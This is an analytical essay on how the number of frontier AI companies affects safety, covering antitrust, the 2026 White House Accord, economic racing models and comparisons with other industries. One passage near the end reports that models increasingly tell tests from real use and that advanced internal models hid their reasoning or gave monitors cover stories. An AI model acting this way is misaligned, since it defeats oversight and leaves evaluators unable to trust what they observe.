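Suppose four AI companies of equal size each spend $10 billion a year on training their next model. None can pause training alone without losing customers. If all four pause for a year, their market shares stay the same, each saves $10 billion, and subscribers keep paying for the existing models. The pause is profitable whether or not it prevents any harm, so outsiders can infer very little about the danger from the companies' enthusiasm for pausing.

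Critics have focused on this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed to slow the race. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse", though they support safety talks with a different structure. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

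Firms have used safety standards to block rival products. In 1980, manufacturers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipes at its annual meeting. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later held that the largest of these manufacturers could be liable under antitrust law.

Cooperation can also lower standards directly. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. That agreement involved only three companies. If having fewer firms makes it easier to agree to raise safety standards, the same is true of agreements to lower them.

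These cases are a good reason to refuse a general exemption, but a weaker reason to forbid every joint pause. A pause that ends when outside evaluators are satisfied, and that leaves companies free to set their own prices, would be harder to abuse than a private agreement about release dates.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, eleven days after the consumers sued, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, summarises the four layers of checks that each company is supposed to have:

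1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent board committee that oversees the results.

The companies also promised to "meet regularly to establish standards", which could raise antitrust concerns. The one-page text contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, and Gan's model predicts that it won't slow the race. The text leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws or regulations".

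The Accord resembles early Responsible Care more than INPO, although it requires outside checks, which Responsible Care long lacked. Companies don't have to publish the results, and the text includes nothing like INPO's shared ratings or its link to insurance. The threat of regulation is also vague. Basu reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

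AI companies may also find it harder than airlines to share what they learn about safety, because some of them want to compete on it. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top" in which customers and job applicants reward the more careful company. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), cites as evidence that rivals took more interest in Anthropic's practices when recruits said they had chosen the company because of them. This competition may raise standards that recruits can see. But a company that profits from looking safer than its rivals has less reason to help them improve or to tell them about its own near misses. Amodei answers that companies can publish their safety methods for others to copy, but they would have to be willing to give up their advantage.

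The second essay, from November 2026, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast companies can let AI improve itself. A legal speed limit would avoid much of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. It would also bind companies that never signed the Accord. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed some training on its own. A company needs no waiver to delay its own training, but its rivals can continue theirs.

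## What do economic models say about the number of AI developers and the risk of catastrophe?

A company that delays training gives its rivals a chance to get ahead, and it may worry about this more when it has more rivals. There has been no AI catastrophe to study, so economists have built mathematical models of the race. In most of the models that vary the number of developers, more developers mean more risk. But that result depends on assumptions about the prize, the companies' resources and what they know about one another.

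### The first model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early, often-cited model in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

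A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

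s × e / μ = 1/n

so each team chooses s = μ/(e × n), or 1 if that is lower. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter and it takes fewer precautions. If μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

If every team knows every team's capability, the figures rise to 67 and 83 percent, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut precautions.

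More teams can also make the race safer, but only when capability matters much more than cutting corners. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. With μ at 1, the risk rises from 56 to 72 percent.

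### Racing for a prize with negative value

In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms shift from safety to speed when more of them share the same resources. They expect to gain from building AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level, beyond which they expect to lose but race anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, whoever builds it. If there is no catastrophe, the winner earns 20. Winning is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16 on average, while letting a rival win is worth −30. Each firm would therefore rather win than let a rival win, even though every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI.

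Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a similar race between two countries. Both suffer the catastrophe no matter which one causes it, so the danger doesn't affect either side's decision about whether to move first. Having only two competitors therefore doesn't rule out this kind of race.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but above the critical number of firms it makes AGI more dangerous. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated market. The three economists, two of whom work at UChicago Harris, suggest limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain (UChicago Harris, 2026). They also find that a government project that puts safety first could make private firms more cautious.

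The result about splitting resources assumes that a new firm brings none of its own. In practice, a new AI company may attract investors who wouldn't have funded the existing ones, which would increase total resources.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that have each developed an AI product that might be unsafe. Each firm can release its product now, or test it first and release it later. A release reveals whether the product is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws the product and pays for part of the harm. A firm that releases first keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

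The table shows one firm's expected profit, using invented numbers. The products are either both safe, with probability 0.7, or both unsafe. A safe market is worth 1 in the first period and 2 in the second. An unsafe release costs 3 in liability, which the firms share if both release. Tests always detect an unsafe product. A firm that releases first keeps 70 percent of the market.

| | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
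|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Test first | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Releasing now is more profitable whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore release untested products and earn 0.60 each, although they would earn 0.70 each if both tested. If the first firm to release kept only 60 percent of the market, releasing now would be more profitable only if the rival did the same. Both firms might then test, or both might release early because each fears the other will.

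Competition can also cause too much delay. If tests are unreliable and the two firms' products have similar flaws, a firm can learn most by watching its rival's release. Each firm then has reason to let the other go first, and neither may release even when both would earn more if they both did. The model assumes that harm stops when a firm withdraws its product, so this result doesn't apply to an irreversible catastrophe.

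Choi and colleagues compare two competing firms with two that coordinate, which is similar to studying a merger. But firms that coordinate maximise their own profit, which isn't always safe. In the model, a monopolist that pays for a tenth of the harm it causes and keeps half of the benefit is too willing to release an AI system.

### When fear of disaster holds both firms back

In the models above, each firm chooses only once or twice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's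 AI improves.

If the danger of getting ahead of safety research is a constant rate λ, there are three possibilities:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown, because either would earn more by racing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or keep to the pace of safety research, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, the firms can sustain restraint, and a race in which both always go at full speed is no longer stable. Even against a rival that never slows, a firm in the lead would gain by slowing to the pace of safety research for a while before racing again.

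With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up and g rises to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms will hold back at much lower levels of danger. Firms have less to gain from racing when safety research moves almost as fast as they do.

These thresholds depend only on how the danger compares with the firms' own profits. The firms lose no more in a disaster that kills bystanders than in one that only bankrupts them, so they may race at a level of danger that the public would find unacceptable.

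Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide a new model until release can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of danger, restraint then lasts only if the delay before release is short enough. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. Those teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that breaks away, so a firm is less likely to break away when its rival can see it doing so.

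### How Gan's model works

The two-firm models can't show what happens when a third or fourth company joins. Gan varies the number of companies and estimates how much faster they go than they would under a common rule.

Each of N companies has its own computing power, which it divides between serving customers, making its AI more capable and researching safety. The race starts with AI that can automate AI engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent of the computing power, so each company chooses only how much to devote to capability. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of them all. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and companies that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

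Delay reduces danger because safety knowledge builds up every month. Let V be the reduction in cumulative danger if every company takes one more month. (If cumulative danger is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).)

Under a common rule, the companies slow down together, so none of them loses ground. The only cost is that their profits arrive a month later, and the monthly discount rate, r, measures that cost. The industry therefore gains from another month of delay as long as V is at least r.

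A company that slows down alone makes only its own project safer, so total danger falls by just V/N. It still bears the cost r, and its chance of winning the prize also falls. That costs it κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected value, where κ measures how much a head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The company accepts another month of delay only if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N

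Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. It rises with N because each company takes into account a smaller share of the danger its speed creates and has more rivals from whom it can take the prize. The prize's share π falls as companies are added, but more slowly than N − 1 rises.

Gan's main example has three companies, a discount rate r of 0.25 percent, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5. A month's delay lowers a company's chance of winning from 33.3 percent to about 31.7 percent, which reduces its expected value by 2.5 percent. Adding the discount rate brings the loss to 2.75 percent. Because the company counts only a third of the danger, it will slow down only if V is at least three times that loss, or 8.25 percent. Under a common rule, a V of 0.25 percent would be enough.

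| | Hurdle, percent per month | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies | 5.0 | 11 percent | 28 months | 53 percent |
| Three companies | 8.3 | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Four companies | 10.6 | 95 percent | 15 months | 81 percent |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

These figures illustrate a scenario and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three companies would spend 50 percent on capability. The row for three companies therefore reflects Gan's assumptions, and only the other rows are results. The common rule also requires almost stopping capability research for years. If the rule could delay the end of the race by at most 12 months, the probability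 of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

### What changes the result

If the probability of catastrophe with three racing companies is 25 percent, instead of 75 percent as in the main example, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The benefit of coordination falls from 69 percentage points to 21. The prize explains on average 44 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, down from 65 percent. The rest comes from each company ignoring the danger it creates for the others.

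The main version of the model assumes that total danger at a given speed is the same however many companies there are, so adding a fourth company makes each of the other three projects less dangerous. It may be more realistic to assume that each project carries its own fixed danger. The hurdle is then 7.5 percent with two companies, 8.3 percent with three and 8.0 percent with four, so a fourth company makes each of the others slightly more willing to slow down. In Gan's calculations, which go up to five companies, total risk still rises with the number of companies because more projects can go wrong.

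If every company published all its capability findings at once, none could get ahead. Each company's research would also advance the whole industry, so the company would take into account all the danger its research added when deciding how fast to go. The companies would therefore slow down as much as they would under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals could use whatever they publish.

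**The White House Accord.** The Accord's audits don't limit speed, so in the model they can help only by improving safety work. Suppose they led every company to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent. The companies would feel able to go faster and would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if a common rule also applied. The model doesn't cover other benefits of audits, such as catching a specific flaw before release.

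**Restraint by one company.** If one of three companies cut its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would be 57 percent. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, as UChicago Harris describes it, a believable promise by one firm to go slowly leads its competitors to slow down too and can leave them all better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small step by slowing down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each company would keep without winning it, where N is the number of companies. This is always true with two companies, but with five the prize would have to be more than 15 times as large.

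### Competition among firms that use AI

Most companies that sell AI products don't build the most capable models themselves. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers one AI provider and several competing customers, such as travel agencies that use the provider's model in a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency pays for the damage. Both the provider and the agencies can pay to train the model to make fewer mistakes.

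Competition leads the agencies to spend more on preventing accidents than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from the others. If the agencies coordinated, they wouldn't count those sales as a gain, because they come from other agencies.

But adding agencies doesn't make each of them spend more on safety. Each has a smaller share of the market, so it saves less by preventing accidents. For example, suppose doubling the safety training halves the cost of accidents, and the agencies' products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). With two agencies, each product gets about 15 percent more safety training than it would if the agencies coordinated. With five, it gets 53 percent more than it would if they coordinated, but 17 percent less than with two agencies. This assumes the agencies do at least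 some of the training themselves.

The provider has more reason to invest when there are more agencies, because one improvement helps all of them. It may still invest too little, since the fees it negotiates don't repay it for the full benefit.

Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors but excludes catastrophes. Its firms can also win customers by being safer. Gan's model leaves out what firms earn from customers during the race, so the fear of losing customers can't restrain them.

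### An experiment with people

Models assume that people follow their incentives. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines how people actually behave in a race, using the choices of 338 online participants who played in pairs. Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round, for example 2.4 points instead of 1 if the rival played safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the winner received 100 points.

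A winner who had chosen unsafe development in any round could lose everything. The chance of this was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. In a nine-round race, two players would earn 59 points each if both always chose safe development, and 68 each if both always chose unsafe development. In the 90 percent group, however, each of the unsafe players would have a 90 percent chance of losing all their points.

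Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Participants chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

The result in the paper's title comes from a later search through the data. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in one version of the analysis. After a round when both had played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version and not significant in another. For participants who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect of a lead was to raise those odds slightly. The evidence that people copy an unsafe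 rival is therefore stronger than the evidence that falling behind leads them to make unsafe choices.

The experiment can't show whether competition made people less safe, because everyone had exactly one rival. Hill and Stein's survey of scientists is better evidence because it varied the amount of competition, although the projects were hypothetical. Also, an unsafe choice in the experiment endangered only the player who made it, while in most of the AI models everyone shares the danger.

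### Which assumptions make more firms more dangerous?

The most important assumption is that finishing first pays much more than finishing second. If a head start didn't improve the odds of winning, the hurdle in Gan's version with a fixed danger per company would be 0.75 percent however many companies there were. Adding a company would still add a project that could fail, but it wouldn't make the others go faster. AI companies would be closer to that case if customers could easily switch to a better model that came out later.

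Companies also ignore most of the harm they do to others. A law that made each company pay for all the harm it caused would weaken this tendency, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe that destroys it.

A less obvious difference between the models is what happens to resources when the number of firms changes. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* divides a fixed total among the firms, while Gan gives every company its own computing power. When Gan's table goes from three companies to two, one company's computing power therefore disappears, whereas in a merger the buyer would keep it. By Gan's formula, a company with twice the computing power that still spent half of it on capability would finish in about 14 months instead of 18. Gan's table doesn't cover this case, in which a merger could remove a rival and still produce a faster leader.

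The models also leave out most of the ways additional companies could help. In Gan's model, companies don't compete for customers by being safer, and one company's safety research doesn't protect the others' systems. *Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) assumes instead that shared safety work becomes more valuable as more developers take part, which can make cooperation the best choice for each of them. If that effect is strong enough, an additional developer could reduce the risk by joining the shared work, but would probably still add to it by staying out.

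## Which findings carry over to frontier AI companies?

At the end of 2026, the few companies that build the most capable AI models are close in capability and subject to mostly voluntary safety rules. The evidence on races to finish first and on inspectors paid by the companies they inspect carries over to them best. The evidence on hospitals, drugs, nuclear plants and banks carries over in part, and the evidence on airline profits hardly at all.

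### The market at the end of 2026

The number of frontier companies depends on how "frontier" is defined. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) count three, or "maybe three and a half". The OECD counts eight developers at the best combination of price and performance, up from two about three years earlier. If the companies had equal market shares, the HHI would be 3,333 with three companies and 1,250 with eight. American merger officials would call the first market highly concentrated but not the second.

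The leading AI companies' models score close to one another, and leads are short. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November on an index that combines many benchmarks. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the same newsletter, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October. The OECD finds that a developer usually stays at the frontier of price and performance for only a few months.

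Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leaders. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts them an average of 8 points behind the best closed models on Epoch's index, or about four months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap from the first day a closed model reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

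The size of the gap depends on the measure. On cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model of October six to seven months behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) cites a general index on which Kimi scored 55, ahead of several closed models and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 and cost twice as much. All these figures compare public models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, so the true gap is probably wider.

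The companies are also less independent than their number suggests. According to the OECD, Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for the main type of AI chip in 2023, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market. Anthropic has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), although Google sells competing models.

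### Fast growth and falling prices

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing show revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo reports that $5.0 billion went on computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives an operating margin of 15 percent excluding stock-based pay and charitable charges, down from 19 percent in the previous quarter.

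The OECD's quality-adjusted index of language model prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading companies' margins.

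Anthropic has plenty of cash, with $146.6 billion available at the end of September. But it has committed to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of its annualized third-quarter revenue. Fixed costs on that scale make a long delay between models expensive.

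### What the companies have done

Competition seems to have influenced several decisions that AI companies made in 2026, but nobody can observe what the same companies would have done with fewer rivals.

In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development. According to The Next Web, the organisers of a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision. The decision fits the racing models, in which a company has little reason to hold back alone. But Anthropic can still delay voluntarily, and its spokesperson told Mills that it had put off the early training of a recent model to improve security. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position. Companies list almost every risk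 they can think of in IPO filings, so the warning doesn't show that competition has stopped a test.

Anthropic announced in October that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. This could be the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for, since one company took a step that exposed it to criticism and its closest rival followed within weeks. Political pressure could explain both decisions just as well, because both companies had signed the White House Accord, which calls for outside checks.

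The Next Web reports that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent. Competition evidently didn't stop Moonshot, which sells at half the price of a leading rival, from taking this precaution. But few customers choose a model for its hacking skills, so the precaution may have lost Moonshot little business. It also doesn't restrict other companies' models. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, another open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

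More than two dozen people told Mills about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI over models that many employees no longer believe are safe to release. Both companies have therefore kept back products that customers would probably pay for. Their lead over other developers may let them wait, which would be a point in favour of concentration. But they are also each other's closest rivals, and that rivalry hasn't made them release the models. Some employees fear that executives will eventually put profit first. Anthropic's spokesperson also acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and a company can keep racing by using an unreleased model to help build the next one.

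### How AI differs from the earlier industries

| Industry | Who bears most of the harm | Can buyers see safety? | Margins | Race to be first | Established safety regulator | Accidents to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Passengers and crew | Hardly | Thin and variable | No | Yes | Few crashes, many incidents |
| Aircraft makers | Passengers and crew | In part | Healthy before the 737 MAX crashes | Strong | Yes | Few crashes |
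| Nuclear plants | Workers, then neighbours | No | High when electricity is expensive | No | Yes | Hundreds of precursors |
| Hospitals | Patients | In part | Depend on fees or bargaining | No | Yes | Many deaths |
| Generic drug makers | Patients | Hardly | Very thin | Sometimes | Yes | Recalls and failed inspections |
| Banks | Owners, depositors, taxpayers | In part | Lower with more rivals | No | Yes | Failures, often in waves |
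| Emissions testers | Outsiders | Yes, but many prefer leniency | State restricts the price of a test | No | Yes | Millions of tests |
| Frontier AI | Users, or everyone in a catastrophe | Everyday faults mostly, severe dangers hardly | 15 percent at Anthropic, adjusted | Strong | Only beginning | Many small faults, no catastrophe |

AI differs most from the other five industries in how much harm it could do to outsiders. Nuclear power comes closest, but the harm from a nuclear accident is geographically limited. In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic also says there that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic IPO*.

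Customers can judge much of what they buy. A programmer, for example, soon notices if a model's code doesn't run. But severe dangers are harder to see, even for specialists. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. Some people who spoke to Mills said that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or produced a cover story for the people monitoring them.

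Regulation is also much weaker than in the other industries. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing severe risks in 2025, but most of this work was voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions had begun to require any of it by law.

AI companies can learn quickly from ordinary faults, because millions of people use their products and an update can correct every copy that the company runs itself. Nobody can update or recall a model that other people have already downloaded. The lack of catastrophes so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If eight companies had each operated for four years without a catastrophe, the formula from Eypasch and colleagues would rule out only a yearly risk above about 9 percent per company. That limit applies to next year's models only if they are no more dangerous than those of four years ago. Analysts can study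 precursors, such as an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that Mills attributes to unreleased models. But they have no agreed model of how such an event could lead to a catastrophe, whereas the NRC has one for a broken generator.

Like nuclear operators, AI companies have a reason to care about their rivals' safety. Anthropic's filing lists "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" as a risk to the company, even if its own models weren't the cause (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

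### Judging each finding

The table separates everyday faults, such as wrong answers, insecure code and outages, from a catastrophe that does vast and irreversible harm, mostly to people who aren't customers.

| Finding from another industry | Transfer to everyday faults | Transfer to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients are safer where hospitals with fixed prices have rivals | Partial | Unlikely |
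| Drug makers with more rivals have more serious recalls | Partial | Partial |
| Less profitable airlines have slightly more accidents | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Minor failures didn't clearly rise when nuclear plants passed to competitive operators | Partial | Unlikely |
| Banks take more risk when rivals reduce their future profits | Unlikely | Partial |
| Inspectors with more rivals are more lenient | Likely | Likely |
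| Racing to finish first lowers quality | Likely | Likely |

AI customers can leave a company whose model makes too many mistakes, as English patients could leave a bad hospital after 2006. About 250 of Anthropic's customers pay it more than $10 million a year, and buyers of that size can test a model before they commit. But AI companies set their own prices, so their market is more like those where hospitals compete on price, and the results there were mixed. Customers' choices do little to prevent a catastrophe, because most users wouldn't notice a safeguard that stops a terrorist from designing a weapon, except perhaps when the model occasionally refuses a harmless request. Some work does protect both customers and the public, since a model that reliably follows its developer's instructions is more useful and easier to control. However, a model that follows its user's instructions better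 can also be more useful to an attacker.

Generic drug makers seem to have skimped on quality where buyers could compare only prices. AI companies could likewise skimp on preventing faults that appear late, such as a security hole in code that otherwise works, or on monitoring for misuse, which costs money and which customers don't see. The finding transfers only in part because the leading AI companies earn more than their running costs, while makers of old generics often don't. It would apply more fully if open models turned AI into a commodity, as investors fear.

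Rose found the clearest link between profits and accidents at small airlines, which may have struggled to raise money. When Anthropic made its third-quarter loss, it had enough cash to cover a loss of that size more than 250 times. It lost money because it was buying computing power quickly, so the loss is not evidence about whether it can afford safety work. The link Rose found could matter for a developer that investors had stopped funding. Madsen's finding that airlines had the most accidents when profits were near their target may be more relevant, because a listed company has to meet investors' expectations every quarter.

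The new owners of nuclear plants had reason to prevent failures that would shut down a profitable reactor. An AI company also loses sales when its service stops, so it has reason to prevent outages. But a dangerous model can keep earning money until somebody intervenes, and AI companies have no equivalent of the NRC to make them stop. The plant sales also didn't test the effect of having more or fewer rivals.

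Everyday faults rarely threaten an AI company's survival, so the evidence on banks applies mainly to catastrophes. Dina reports that before Anthropic's listing, people familiar with its plans expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Almost all of that value comes from future profit, much like a bank's charter value, and a catastrophe could destroy it. Suppose skipping a safety test raises the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, for an expected harm of $10 billion. If the catastrophe would wipe out a $2 trillion company, its owners' expected loss from skipping the test is $2 billion, so they would pay up to that amount for it.

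Now suppose the test takes a month, during which a rival captures 1 percent of the company's value. The test costs the owners $20 billion, so they skip it. Yet society would lose little from the delay, because the rival gains most of what the company loses. Playing safe helps a bank keep its charter value, but an AI company that does so may lose value to a faster competitor. The bank finding therefore carries over only to the extent that AI companies can take precautions without losing ground to rivals.

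The evidence on inspectors applies to the outside evaluators of AI companies. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners stationed inside banks, but a bank can't choose its examiner. An evaluator that depends on a company for access, work or payment has reason to avoid offending it, especially if the company could replace it with another evaluator. The Gujarat experiment suggests that having someone other than the company assign and pay the evaluators would reduce this problem.

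Like the garage, AI companies also decide which customers to refuse. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or terms. On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Many of these breaches may be harmless, but strict enforcement would cost the company sales, and customers it turns away can go to a rival or download an open model.

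Hill and Stein's evidence on races to be first carries over best, because the leading AI companies are within months of one another and compete to release first. In the everyday market, the race should be milder than in structural biology. Customers can switch when a better model appears, so finishing second is still valuable, and an update can fix most mistakes.

A race to build AI that improves itself could be much more intense, since a small lead might grow instead of fading. Rijo quotes Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. In such a race, companies would have the strongest incentive to hurry when building the systems whose failures would be hardest to undo. The protein studies support the direction of this effect, but we can't use them to estimate its size when the stakes are so much higher.

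### The case for fewer companies

The finding about the time race transfers best to frontier AI, and it supports the case for fewer companies. A company with a four-month lead can spend three months on testing and still release first, which a company with a two-week lead can't do. Fewer companies would also mean fewer copies of the most dangerous models for thieves to steal, and scarce expert evaluators would be spread across fewer places.

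According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. A few American companies under one government might therefore be able to slow down together without a foreign rival immediately overtaking them. Larger profits could also help pay for expensive safety research. Goldstein and Salib argue that some market power gives AI companies a reason to innovate, and that antitrust rules could raise prices and lower quality in the long run, though they are writing about ordinary quality rather than safety.

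Mergers among the leading AI companies don't remove the companies behind them. Goldstein and Salib point out that matching the best model six months late costs far less than building it first, and they expect this to continue. A merged leader that paused for a year would probably lose its lead to companies outside the merger. A merger would end the race among the leaders only if it left just one of them. To slow the race, a government would also have to restrain the followers, and a rule that could do that might make the mergers unnecessary.

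### The case for more companies

A government can't easily punish an AI company whose models run hospitals, banks and power grids, just as the FDA can't easily close a dominant drug factory. If there are several suppliers, the regulator can suspend one and customers can move to another. The regulator can also compare suppliers, so a company can't plausibly call a safeguard impossible when a rival already uses it. The OECD warns that dominant AI companies could use lobbying to shape the rules that apply to them, which is easier when no competitor argues the other side.

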